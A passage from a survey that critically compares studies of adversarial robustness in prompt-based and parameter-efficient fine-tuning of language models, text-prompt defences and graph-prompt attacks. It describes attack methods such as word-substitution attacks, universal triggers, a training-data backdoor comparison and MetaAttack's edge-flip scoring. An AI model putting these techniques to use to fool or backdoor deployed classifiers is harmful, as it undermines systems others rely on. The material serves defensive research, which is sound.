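Raman and colleagues propose two reasons for the gain. The first is that a conventional output layer starts with random weights, and training it may distort what the model learned in pre-training. The second is that filling in a blank matches the pre-training task.

RoBERTa-base's usual output layer has two matrices, which for BoolQ contain 589,824 and 1,536 parameters. The researchers either removed the first matrix, fitted the second before training the rest of the model, or replaced both with the layer that RoBERTa already uses to predict words. The next table shows accuracy under TextFooler attacks.

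| Output layer | Random at the start | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new matrices (conventional) | Both | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| Two new matrices, second fitted first | Large matrix | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Small matrix only | Small matrix | 37.4% | 46.7% |
| Small matrix only, fitted first | Nothing | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| Word-prediction layer on the special token | Nothing | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Word-prediction layer on the blank, one template | Nothing | 35.9% | 48.6% |
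| Word-prediction layer on the blank, four templates | Nothing | 42.9% | 51.4% |

Removing the large random matrix raised accuracy by 9.2 points on BoolQ and 3.8 on AG News. The small matrix seems harmless, since fitting it beforehand made almost no difference. These results support the first explanation.

The second explanation has much weaker support. On BoolQ, a model that filled in the blank in one template did no better than a conventional model without the large matrix. That template was the least robust of the four, but the four templates used separately still averaged only 37.2%. On AG News, models that filled in a blank scored 1.4 to 2.1 points higher than the versions without a large random matrix, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs.

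Averaging four templates accounts for 7.0 of the 14.7 points that prompting gained on BoolQ. Raman and colleagues suggest that several templates are harder to attack at once. Averaging is not the only source of the gain, as they say, because one template still beat the conventional model by 7.7 points. But they did not average several conventional models, which might also have been harder to attack. Using four templates also made prediction about 1.45 times slower.

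To support the second explanation, the researchers repeated the comparison with a RoBERTa model without pre-training. The prompt-based model's advantage disappeared. On BoolQ, it scored 11.7% under TextFooler, while the conventional model scored 14.8%. But the first explanation predicts the same result, because a random layer cannot distort pre-trained knowledge in a model that has none. The test shows that the gain depends on pre-training, but not which explanation is correct.

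Another experiment replaced the label words "false" and "true" with the meaningless "jack" and "john". Accuracy on BoolQ under TextFooler was 42.1%, almost the same as with the proper words. The researchers note that this is higher than the 37.4% for the conventionally fine-tuned model with only the small matrix, although both models learn roughly the same number of new values. They attribute the difference to prompting's match with pre-training, but the "jack" and "john" model also averaged four templates, which could explain the difference equally well.

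The result for names does not hold for small training sets, where Gao, Fisch and Chen found that swapping "great" and "terrible" lowered accuracy considerably. A full training set is large enough for the model to learn a new meaning for almost any word.

### Few labelled examples

*Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Verma and colleagues, 2023) compared prompting with conventional fine-tuning on six GLUE tasks: SST-2 and five sentence-pair tasks (QQP, RTE, QNLI and two versions of MNLI). The study used ALBERT-xxlarge (235 million parameters) and measured robustness on AdvGLUE, a set of human-checked adversarial examples that other researchers had prepared against different models.

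One baseline was conventional fine-tuning with all the labelled data, which they call full supervision. The other methods used 64 examples per label:

- Conventional fine-tuning trained a new output layer along with the model.
- LM-BFF, the method of Gao, Fisch and Chen, used one template and put a worked example of each label beside the text. It averaged predictions over different sets of worked examples.
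- PET trained models with four pairs of templates and label words and averaged their predictions.
- iPET added 500 unlabelled texts to PET. Over three rounds, models trained on different samples supplied labels for each other's next round of training.

The next table gives average accuracy over the six tasks and the drop rate on AdvGLUE. The last column gives the share of above-chance accuracy lost, assuming chance accuracy is 50% with two labels and 33% with three.

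| Method | Clean | AdvGLUE | Drop rate | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% | 69% |
| Conventional, few examples | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% | 70% |
| LM-BFF | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% | 81% |
| PET | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% | 63% |
| iPET | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% | 62% |

Nookala and colleagues conclude from the drop rates that LM-BFF is less robust than conventional fine-tuning with the same number of examples. On AdvGLUE, however, the two methods were almost equally accurate, and each was ahead on three of the six tasks. The conventional model's drop rate is low largely because its clean accuracy was poor. On RTE, which has two labels, it scored 56.9% on clean text, so its accuracy could not fall far before reaching chance. As a share of clean accuracy above chance, its loss was about the same as the fully supervised model's. LM-BFF still lost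 the most by this measure, so the weak conventional baseline does not fully explain LM-BFF's poor result.

The evidence that LM-BFF is less robust than full supervision is weaker. The two methods' average drop rates differ by only 1.6 points. The researchers report that LM-BFF had the larger drop on four tasks, but their accuracy figures show this on only three.

PET and iPET had lower drop rates than full supervision, although the fully supervised model remained the most accurate on AdvGLUE. Nookala and colleagues attribute the lower drop rates to PET's use of several prompts and iPET's use of unlabelled data. Raman and colleagues' results also suggest that several prompts help, but these comparisons do not isolate the effect of either the prompts or the unlabelled data. PET also differs from LM-BFF in its label words, length of training and lack of worked examples. The two iPET models each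 had their own sample of 64 examples per label, so together they may have been trained on twice as many labelled texts as the other methods. iPET beat PET by only 0.9 points on AdvGLUE and had a slightly higher drop rate.

The researchers varied the number of examples and model size for LM-BFF on two tasks. Increasing the number of examples per label from 16 to 256 raised accuracy on adversarial SST-2 from 56.5% to 63.1%, and on adversarial MNLI from 49.1% to 53.6%. They report that the relative drop from clean to adversarial accuracy shrank slightly on both tasks. In their figures, it fell from 39% to 33% on SST-2 but rose from 29% to 36% on MNLI, because clean accuracy improved faster.

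Larger versions of ALBERT were also more accurate on adversarial text. Accuracy on SST-2 rose from 34.2% with the smallest version (12 million parameters) to 54.1% with the largest, and accuracy on MNLI rose from 32.9% to 47.1%. The relative drop in accuracy shrank considerably on SST-2 but hardly changed on MNLI. The smallest model did about as well as guessing on adversarial MNLI, so its relative drop could not have been much larger.

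The choice of pre-trained model mattered more than the choice of method. With LM-BFF on adversarial SST-2, RoBERTa-large scored 58.8%, while BERT-large, a model of similar size, scored 29.9%. Studies that use different models can therefore reach different conclusions about prompting even if they are otherwise alike.

### Whether data, attack or access explains the disagreement

The amount of training data alone does not explain the prompt-based model's greater robustness. Raman and colleagues also trained on samples of AG News, from 60 examples up to 10% of the data set, and the prompt-based model was more robust at every sample size. With 5% of the data, it was about as robust as a conventional model trained on all of it. The conventional model hardly learned the task from 60 examples, so its poor result there was partly due to low clean accuracy. But prompt-based models were still more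 robust than conventional models with the same clean accuracy.

Triggers worked less well on models tuned with more examples, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether the gap between prompting and conventional fine-tuning closes with a full training set.

The type of attack may explain more. Xu and colleagues inserted words between the text and the blank, while Raman and colleagues mostly replaced words within the text. Even random insertions changed correct answers more than twice as often in the prompt-based models as in the conventional ones, although average accuracy on clean inputs was similar. The random words were chosen without a search, so the attacker's knowledge cannot explain this difference. It may arise because words beside the blank change which word fits there, while a conventional model has no blank. AdvGLUE mixes several kinds of attack, and its results for few-shot models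 fall between those of the other two studies.

The attacker's access to the model probably explains much of the rest. In Raman and colleagues' experiments, the attacker queried the finished model and could search for its weaknesses however it had been trained. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker only the pre-trained model, which conventional fine-tuning then changed too much for the triggers to keep working. They tried two search objectives for conventional models without finding stronger triggers, but Arockiaraj and colleagues succeeded with access to the finished model.

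A plausible but untested explanation for these findings is that prompt-based fine-tuning leaves more of the pre-trained model intact. This would preserve knowledge that helps the model recognise a sentence after a word has changed, but also weaknesses that an outsider can find in the public model. Attacking a conventionally fine-tuned model that lacks the large random matrix would be one way to test this. If removing the matrix preserves more of the pre-trained model, this version should resist word substitution better than an ordinary conventional model but be more vulnerable to triggers prepared in advance.

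None of these three studies ran both kinds of attack on the same pair of models. None gave the trigger search access to the finished model under both training methods, or compared several averaged prompts with the same number of averaged, conventionally fine-tuned models.

### Soft prompts and low-rank adaptation

Many developers now choose between methods that train only a few parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pre-trained weights and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices. The model then uses W + BA in place of a matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 learned numbers instead of 589,824. A soft prompt adds no correction to the weight matrices.

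*Look Within or Look Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares both methods with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. It uses AdvGLUE and Adversarial SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions with misleading text. The table gives accuracy on the adversarial versions, which for SQuAD is the share of answers that match the reference exactly.

| Model and test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | Prefix |
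|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, AdvGLUE | 36.6% | 30.9% | 34.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, AdvGLUE | 55.4% | 54.0% | 55.3% |
| RoBERTa-base, SQuAD | 70.1% | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, SQuAD | 74.9% | 71.1% | 72.8% |
| OPT-13B, SQuAD | 62.4% | 61.5% | 59.6% |

Full fine-tuning did best in every row, though its lead over the prefix with RoBERTa-large on AdvGLUE was negligible. Neither the prefix nor LoRA was consistently better than the other. With OPT-13B, the prefix scored lower than LoRA but also had a lower drop rate (14% compared with 18%), because its clean accuracy was lower too.

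Liu and colleagues also argue mathematically that training few parameters makes a model more sensitive to disturbances. Their formula describes disturbances to the model's parameters, so it does not show that the model is more sensitive to changes in the input text.

By contrast, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, cite a 2025 evaluation by More that found LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning to noise and adversarial changes. In their own test, they trained LoRA and two similar methods on progressively fewer clean examples from Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, then tested them on questions with swapped words. Accuracy on the altered questions fell sharply, in some cases by more than 50% with under 1,000 examples. This drop reflects both sensitivity to swapped words and the lower accuracy that normally comes with little training data.

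The ranking may also depend on when the attacker acts. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025), LoRA resisted backdoors planted in the training data better than full fine-tuning. Under an attack with several triggers, accuracy was 89.1% with LoRA and 82.9% with full fine-tuning, although the second figure varied widely between runs. An update with few parameters may have less capacity to learn a backdoor, but this does not imply that it handles altered inputs better after training.

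The models attacked after training in these comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning were BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2, released in 2018 and 2019, and OPT-13B, released in 2022. None of them is instruction-tuned. Computing time is one obstacle to testing larger models. Raman and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and each attack still took about a day on one graphics processor. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a general lack of research on how adapted language models withstand attacks. A useful comparison for instruction-tuned models would also include a handwritten prompt with no further training, because such models can already do many of these tasks from an instruction alone.

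## Defence trials for text prompts

To help a prompted model withstand altered text, developers can change the learned prompt, the written prompt or the model's weights. A high score under attack is strong evidence for a defence only if the attacker knew about the defence, the test included perturbations not used in tuning, and the model stayed accurate on clean text. None of the trials below meets the first condition, because the researchers report no attacks designed against their own defences.

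### A second prefix for each batch

An altered text can give a model unusual activations even when a reader sees little difference. Robust prefix-tuning, the defence that Yang and Liu developed, tries to make these activations normal again. It leaves the language model and its trained prefix as they are and adds a second prefix while the model is in use:

1. Run the training texts through the model with the trained prefix. For each text that the model labels correctly, record the activations at the position where it predicts the label.
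2. In each of the bottom three layers, find the directions in which these activations vary most. These directions are the reference for correct behaviour.
3. When a batch of new texts arrives, add a second prefix to the trained one and adjust it for 5 or 10 steps, so that the batch's activations move closer to the reference. Each batch gets its own second prefix.

Let H be the batch's activations in one layer, with one row per text, and let V be a matrix whose columns are the reference directions. Then HVVᵀ is the part of H that lies within the reference. The second prefix minimises the size of what is left over,

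‖H − HVVᵀ‖,

added up over the three layers.

In an invented example where activations have two numbers, positive reviews normally give activations near (5, 0) and negative reviews near (−5, 0), so the reference is the horizontal axis. An attacked positive review gives (−1, 3), which is 3 away from the axis. Moving it to either (−1, 0) or (4, 0) reduces the distance to zero, but only (4, 0) is likely to produce the answer "positive". The method needs no labels for new texts, but without them it cannot target the correct label.

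The trial used five attacks. PWWS searches for synonyms that cause errors, VIPER swaps letters for look-alike characters, and SCPN paraphrases the sentence. The other two are TextBugger and a three-token universal trigger placed before every text. The table gives accuracy on SST-2 film reviews and includes adversarial prefix-tuning, a rival defence that changes how the first prefix is trained.

| Prefix | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Trigger |
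|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.48% | 16.64% | 1.92% | 31.58% | 8.84% | 5.05% |
| Standard, with second prefix | 92.59% | 50.36% | 44.65% | 58.54% | 46.68% | 85.72% |
| Adversarial, 20 epochs | 89.51% | 32.02% | 17.35% | 43.33% | 27.38% | 8.57% |
| Adversarial, 100 epochs | 93.74% | 30.53% | 8.18% | 33.11% | 27.51% | 8.95% |
| Adversarial, 100 epochs, with second prefix | 93.79% | 57.55% | 43.60% | 60.68% | 57.17% | 91.05% |

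The second prefix worked best against triggers. In one case, adding the trigger "lifts mates who" before the review "it's just filler" changed the answer from negative to positive. Without the defence, the trigger words had the highest importance scores, which combine attention with gradients. With the defence, "filler" scored highest, as it had in the clean review. Unlike the perplexity filters described earlier, this defence deletes nothing from the text.

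The gains against the other four attacks are less impressive than they look. The standard model with a second prefix scored between 44.65% and 58.54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On SNLI, a sentence-pair task, it scored between 33.64% and 43.37% against the same attacks, where guessing gives 33%. Much of the gain may therefore come from stopping the attack from pushing the model towards the wrong label, without helping the model find the right one. On AG News, the defended model scored 48% to 54% against three of the four attacks, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the undefended model had already scored about 43% against each.

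### Unknown attacks and clean accuracy

In the main tests, Yang and Liu chose the learning rate and the number of steps for the second prefix separately for each kind of test data. A real service would not know which attack, if any, a text had undergone. They therefore ran another test that mixed two kinds of text, processed the texts one at a time, and kept the settings that had worked best against triggers. On a mixture of clean reviews and TextBugger reviews, the defence raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained prefix from 60.65% to 69.71%. With separate settings for each half, the accuracy would have been 74.66%.

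The published averages can be used to estimate how much of this shortfall fell on clean text. The defended model scored 69.71% on clean and TextBugger reviews together, and 70.04% on trigger and TextBugger reviews together. The same TextBugger reviews make up half of each mixture, so the 0.33-point gap means that accuracy was 0.66 points lower on clean reviews than on reviews with triggers. The model had scored 87.37% on triggers when it processed texts one at a time. If that figure also applies here, clean accuracy was about 87%, compared with almost 94% without the defence. The same calculation with PWWS in place of TextBugger gives about 86%. The defence therefore seems to preserve clean accuracy only when its settings are chosen for clean text.

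Processing texts one at a time also weakened the defence against triggers. With a standard first prefix, accuracy fell from 85.72% to 73.09%. The method normally subtracts the batch's average activation before measuring the distance to the reference, which is impossible with a single text. Subtracting the average of the training texts instead raised accuracy to 87.92%, although accuracy under VIPER fell from 43.99% to 40.25%.

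An attacker who knew about the defence could look for an edit that changes the label while keeping the activations close to the reference. The second prefix would then have little distance to reduce. The trial does not show how hard such edits are to find.

### Adversarial prefix-tuning and its cost

Adversarial prefix-tuning uses the same kind of adversarial training as Raman and colleagues, with shifted word vectors, but adjusts only the prefix P. With r for the shift, the aim is to

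minimise over P the average of [ maximum of L(x + r, y; P) over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε ].

The search for r takes ten gradient steps per update, so training is slow. The adversarial version completed 20 epochs (passes through the training data) in the time standard prefix-tuning took to complete 100. Their training losses were then about the same, and the adversarial prefix was more robust against all five attacks, but its clean accuracy was three points lower.

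Training for the full 100 epochs restored clean accuracy but lost some of the robustness. Accuracy fell from 17.35% to 8.18% under VIPER and from 43.33% to 33.11% under paraphrasing. Neither version was robust to triggers. Yang and Liu suggest that shifting the vectors of existing words resembles an attack within the sentence, so it does not train the model to handle a phrase added in front.

Training on real attacked texts had a similar result. After 100 epochs with PWWS examples, accuracy under PWWS was 56.62%, higher than with the second prefix alone. But between 20 and 100 epochs, accuracy fell from 42.12% to 23.01% under VIPER and from 48.11% to 38.55% under paraphrasing. Testing only with PWWS would have shown the improvement from longer training but missed these declines.

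On SST-2, standard training took 370 minutes on one graphics processor and adversarial training took 1,770. The second prefix took one minute to prepare and increased the time to label 1,821 reviews from 0.3 to 1.0 minutes. Yang and Liu call this increase negligible, which is true for a test set, but a service would incur the extra time on every text. At these rates, the extra labelling time would exceed the extra 1,400 minutes of adversarial training after about 3.6 million reviews. On SNLI, labelling took nine times as long with the defence as without it. A prefix takes up 1.9 megabytes and the reference 12, compared with 725 for a fully fine-tuned copy of the model.

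### Correcting the question before answering it

Many commercial models do not let users add learned vectors, but anyone can rewrite the text before the model answers. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of the same name (RoP) that has a model repair a question, then answer it in a separate step.

In the error-correction stage, GPT-4o makes altered copies of training questions. It is then shown pairs of altered and original questions and writes an instruction for turning the altered version back into the original. For misspelt questions, the instruction tells the model to correct the spelling and improve readability while keeping the meaning and the answer choices. The model under test receives this instruction, some of the pairs as examples, and the new question, and returns a corrected version.

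In the guidance stage, GPT-4o receives corrected questions with their answers and writes an instruction for solving them. The model then answers the new question using this instruction and the corrected examples. Both stages use an existing method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which infers an instruction from inputs and outputs.

The main test used GPT-3.5-turbo on six sets of arithmetic problems. Its average accuracy was 84.3% with no defence and no perturbation. The table gives the averages for perturbed questions.

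| Perturbation | No defence | Chain of thought | APE alone | RoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or changed letters ("tmies") | 77.5% | 80.2% | 76.7% | 82.2% |
| Look-alike characters ("tīmês") | 76.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% | 82.3% |
| Words out of order ("older 6 times") | 78.4% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| Words that sound alike ("bee" for "be") | 72.2% | 79.0% | 76.9% | 81.7% |
| Distracting insertions | 58.9% | 58.4% | 62.4% | 74.0% |

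A distracting insertion adds plausible facts that do not affect the answer. In a problem about Ruby's age, for example, the added text describes a clock she bought for $45. For this perturbation, Mu and colleagues report that RoP improved on the baselines by an average of 16.1%. That figure matches the difference in percentage points between RoP and the mean of four alternatives, one of which, PromptAgent, scored only 52.0%. RoP scored 15.1 points higher than an undefended model and 11.6 points higher than the best alternative.

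These gains depend on knowing what kind of error to expect. RoP used a separate correction instruction for each type of perturbation, written from examples of that type. The instruction for distracting insertions tells the model to remove details that don't affect the question, which effectively describes the attack. The published results don't cover a single instruction used for all five types, or a type that was absent from tuning. GPT-4o wrote the perturbed test questions without searching for the versions that would most harm the defended model.

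Removing details can itself cause errors. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, distracting insertions lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy only from 77.56% to 74.77%, and RoP lowered it further to 70.84%. The correction may have deleted useful details, which are usually harder to identify in an everyday question than the relevant numbers in an arithmetic problem.

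Correction accounted for most of the benefit in an ablation test on three of the arithmetic data sets. For changed letters, average accuracy was 72.1% without a defence, 76.5% with correction only and 77.4% with both stages. For words that sound alike, it was 68.9%, 73.2% and 76.6% respectively. Asking the model to correct and answer in one step gave 68.7% for changed letters, worse than no defence. An ordinary spellchecker was less reliable than RoP. On one data set it lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%, whereas RoP raised it to 95.3%. Mu and colleagues explain that a spellchecker looks at each word alone and may replace a key term with an unrelated one.

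The effect on clean questions is unknown because the tables give no RoP scores for them. Some of the improvement probably comes from the guidance instruction and worked examples helping the model solve such problems in general, rather than from robustness. On one data set, RoP scored 94.0% on questions with words that sound alike, while the undefended model scored 90.5% on the clean originals. Repair alone cannot explain the higher score, because it cannot make a question easier than the original.

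More capable models also gained less from the defences. Mu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini on AQUA, the hardest of the six data sets. With distracting insertions, the average was 77.43% without a defence, 79.40% with chain of thought and 79.92% with RoP. Romanou and colleagues also found only a small benefit from written reasoning on Claude Opus 4.5. All of these models predate the current generation.

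RoP used between 1,378 and 1,760 tokens per AQUA question, compared with 579 to 848 without a defence. The RoP figures include the tokens used to write the instructions once, spread over only 254 questions. For changed letters, these tokens made up almost half of the total. Without them, RoP used about 795 tokens per question, compared with 628 for the undefended model. The user also has to wait for two answers from the model instead of one.

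### PertBench and automatically optimised prompts

APE is one of several methods that use a language model to search for a better instruction. They usually score candidates on clean text, so a winning instruction might work only on clean text. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, built the benchmark PertBench to test this possibility. It covers six classification data sets, a text-simplification task and a summarisation task, with nine kinds of perturbation in two groups:

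- **Typographical changes:** typos, changed letters, extra characters and meaningless user names.
- **Changes of wording:** synonyms, deleted filler words, added neutral words, paraphrases and changes of syntax.

In each of several rounds, a language model makes changes intended to lower performance while keeping the meaning, and the procedure selects versions that lower performance and remain similar to the original. Average semantic similarity on the classification data sets was between 80% and 86%. This may be too low for SST-5, which grades reviews as terrible, bad, okay, good or great, because replacing a word with a near-synonym can move a review from one grade to the next.

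Adding extra characters had little or no negative effect on any task, and adding meaningless user names often improved classification. The main tests therefore include only the perturbations that lowered scores, which makes the benchmark harder than a random mixture of all nine perturbations.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, handwritten prompts averaged 72.9% on the perturbed classification data. Prompts from EvoPrompt, which combines and varies prompts over many generations to improve them, averaged 50.4%. With GPT-4o-mini, prompts from APE and two similar methods averaged between 24.5% and 45.9%. Shi and colleagues conclude that automatically generated prompts are not robust.

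A low score under perturbation is a sign of fragility only if the clean score is much higher, so EvoPrompt's low scores do not establish that its prompts are fragile. EvoPrompt scored 1.5% on TREC, a task of sorting questions into six types, and Shi and colleagues trace the failure to the prompt. It tells the model to answer the questions and never mentions two of the six types, so a model that followed it would fail on clean questions too. EvoPrompt had also optimised the prompt for a much smaller model, Alpaca-7B. Without TREC and SST-5, where its scores were also extremely low, EvoPrompt averaged 72.3%, still 14 points below the handwritten prompts, but that gap could also exist on clean inputs.

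One of the paper's tables does list clean scores for GPT-4o-mini, including 2% for EvoPrompt on TREC, which would confirm that the prompt failed even on clean text. However, on all three data sets, the table's clean scores for Shi and colleagues' own method are identical to the scores other tables give for typographical changes, so the columns may be mislabelled.

### The PGO optimiser

Shi and colleagues' own method, PGO (Pseudo Gradient Optimization), adds perturbed text to the search for a prompt. It starts from a handwritten prompt and repeats these steps five times:

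1. A language model perturbs a few texts. It applies the typographical changes one after another to the same text, but makes a separate version for each change of wording, because several of these together could alter the meaning.
2. The model compares the perturbed texts with the originals and describes the general difference.
3. The model receives this description and the current prompt, and writes an improved prompt along with paraphrases of it.
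4. The method scores the candidates on each perturbation that harms the task and keeps the best one.

The description in step 2 is the "pseudo gradient". It guides the next change as a real gradient does, but it is in ordinary words, so the method doesn't need access to a model's parameters.

PGO averaged 74.3% on perturbed classification data, only 1.4 points better than the handwritten prompts. The paper prints this average as 73.2%, which does not match the scores in that row. A version without the perturbation step averaged 70.8%. Simply giving the optimiser a mixture of perturbed texts averaged 72.3%, slightly worse than the handwritten prompts.

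The gain was much larger for summaries. ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100 for the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, rose from 14.98 to 21.25 under typographical changes and from 15.00 to 21.90 under changes of wording. Part of the gain probably came from a better summarisation prompt, since the version without the perturbation step scored about 18.2 in both conditions. The perturbation step added roughly another three points.

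PGO is the only written-prompt defence here that was tested on unfamiliar perturbations. A prompt tuned on typographical changes scored 21.26 when summarising texts with changed wording, almost as high as the 21.90 for a prompt tuned on changed wording. This result is encouraging, but it could also arise if both prompts were simply better at asking for summaries. Shi and colleagues found that, on clean classification data, PGO's prompts did best on SST-5 and TREC and about as well as the best alternatives on SST-2 and customer reviews. The test perturbations were not designed to attack the final prompts.

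PGO's search used between 26,000 and 1.04 million tokens, depending on the task, while EvoPrompt needed at least 4.2 million on SST-5. After the search, the model reads one prompt and answers once, so PGO avoids RoP's extra step for each question.

### Stability on clinical records

PertBench alters the text that a prompt applies to, but hospitals and software vendors also reword the prompt itself. If a harmless rewording changed the answer about a patient, the change would be hard to justify. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues therefore made stability part of the goal when choosing a prompt in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026).

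Their measure is the flip rate, the share of predictions that change when a paraphrase replaces the base prompt. For a prompt P, they maximise

J(P) = λ₁ · accuracy(P) − λ₂ · flip rate(P),

with both weights set to 0.5. Setting λ₂ to zero gives ordinary optimisation for accuracy, which served as the comparison.

Suppose one prompt has an accuracy of 90% and a flip rate of 20%, while another has an accuracy of 87% and a flip rate of 8%. Their scores are 0.35 and 0.395, so the method chooses the second, whose accuracy is three percentage points lower but whose flip rate is 12 points lower. The score must include accuracy because a prompt that gave every patient the same label, regardless of wording, would have a flip rate of zero.

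In each round, a language model paraphrases the current prompt, and the method records which examples flip and which are wrong. The method then gives these failures to the language model, which proposes new prompts. The method accepts the best candidate only if it improves J.

The trial used de-identified medical records. Two tasks came from MedAlign, a collection of instructions that clinicians wrote for real patient records. In one, the model had to decide whether the record contained enough information to carry out an instruction, and in the other, whether another model's response was correct. The third task was to identify the subtype of multiple sclerosis in a neurology note, with six possible labels, including "not documented".

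Kolbeinsson and colleagues report that including stability lowered flip rates across tasks and models, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy. They also found that a more accurate model was not necessarily more stable, and that a model could look well calibrated (its stated confidence matched how often it was right) and still be sensitive to paraphrases. Confidence did give some warning of instability. With MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, the examples that never flipped were mostly those where one label scored far above the other.

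The evaluation sets were small, with at most 100 or 200 examples per task. With 100 examples and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is three percentage points, so a modest loss of accuracy is hard to measure. The optimisation loop also uses an evaluation set to select prompts, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues describe drawing only one set of examples per task, so some of the improvement may be specific to those examples. The trial had no attacker and used language-model paraphrases both to tune and to measure stability. It is relevant to routine rewording by colleagues and vendors, but not to deliberately harmful edits or to errors in the records.

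### Training the weights

Full fine-tuning adjusts far more parameters than prefix tuning does. To compare the two, Yang and Liu fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights on SST-2, once in the standard way and once with the same adversarial shifts they had used for the prefix.

| Full fine-tuning | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.68% | 24.77% | 4.61% | 30.15% | 17.74% | 23.89% |
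| Adversarial | 93.63% | 48.38% | 33.44% | 48.27% | 44.59% | 14.17% |

Adversarial training helped the full model much more than it helped the prefix, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Under PWWS and TextBugger, the full model came within about two points of the standard prefix combined with a second prefix, without separate settings for each attack. The training shifts differ from the test edits, so this gain does not come from training on the same attacks. This agrees with Raman and colleagues' results for word substitution. But the full model became more vulnerable to triggers, and each task needs its own copy of all the weights.

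Consistency training changes the loss instead of only changing the training texts. The model learns to give the correct answer on the original text and also to give similar probabilities for the original and an altered version. With f(x) for the model's output probabilities, a common form is

L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)),

where x′ is the altered text and β sets the weight of the second term. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for a version with a typo, then

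KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

Both versions receive the right label here, but the loss still penalises the drop in confidence, which one more typo might turn into a wrong answer. The second term also needs no label, so a developer can apply it to unlabelled text.

Yang and Liu tried this loss on a prefix, using the most harmful shift of the word vectors as the altered version. With β = 4, accuracy on the SST-2 development set stayed at zero for all 20 epochs. With β = 1, it stayed at zero for 15 epochs, rose to about 27% in the seventeenth and returned to zero in the nineteenth. A model that always answered "positive" would have scored about 50%, so Yang and Liu's model must usually have produced words that were not labels. A model can reduce the consistency term to zero by giving the same output for every text, and the prefix may have got stuck near such a solution.

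Yang and Liu attribute the failure to the small number of parameters in a prefix, but they did not test this explanation by running the same loss on the full model. Most of the stronger adversarial training methods for text classifiers at the time included a term of this kind, and Yang and Liu left those methods out of their comparison because of this failure and the long training times. Their second prefix outperformed a simple form of adversarial training, but they did not compare it with the strongest defences that change the weights.

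## Attack and defence trials for graph prompts

Consistency training failed on Yang and Liu's text prefix, but a similar loss has worked on a graph prompt in Adversarial Graph Prompting (AGP), Zhang and colleagues' method for training a prompt on attacked graphs. The other main defence, Song and colleagues' GPromptShield, is designed to learn a good prompt from a graph that an attacker has already altered.

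GPromptShield is the older of the two. Song and colleagues published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, and Zhang and colleagues cite that version in their January 2026 paper. An online copy of GPromptShield has a later date but describes the same method.

### Edge flips

To flip an edge means to add it if the two nodes have no edge and to remove it if they do. Song and colleagues used four ways of choosing flips, and set each budget as a share of the edges in the original graph:

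- **Random attack (50%):** flips edges without regard to what the nodes are.
- **DICE (50%):** removes edges between nodes with the same label and adds edges between nodes with different labels. It needs the labels but no model.
- **Heuristic attack (50%):** follows simple rules intended to make the labelled nodes unrepresentative of the rest.
- **MetaAttack (25%):** uses gradients to find the flips that do the most harm to a model trained on the altered graph.

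These budgets are large. The experiments use a version of the Cora citation network with 2,485 scientific articles and 5,069 edges. A 25% budget allows 1,267 flips and a 50% budget allows 2,534.

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, developed MetaAttack by treating the graph's edges as settings of the training process, like the learning rate. The attacker trains a substitute GNN by gradient descent,

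θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α · (gradient of the training loss at θ(t)).

Every training step uses the graph, so the final parameters depend on every edge. Working backwards through all the steps gives the meta-gradient, which measures how the loss after training would change if each entry of the adjacency matrix changed slightly.

An edge can only be present or absent, so the attack converts the meta-gradient into a score for each possible flip. With g(u,v) for the meta-gradient and A(u,v) for the current entry, the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) gives the score as

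S(u,v) = g(u,v) · (1 − 2A(u,v)).

The factor in brackets is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one. If g is 0.3 for a missing edge, adding the edge scores 0.3. If g is −0.5 for an existing edge, removing it scores 0.5, so the attack removes that edge first. It skips flips that would exceed its limits on noticeable changes, for example by altering the distribution of node degrees (numbers of neighbours) too much. After each flip, it retrains the substitute and recalculates the scores.

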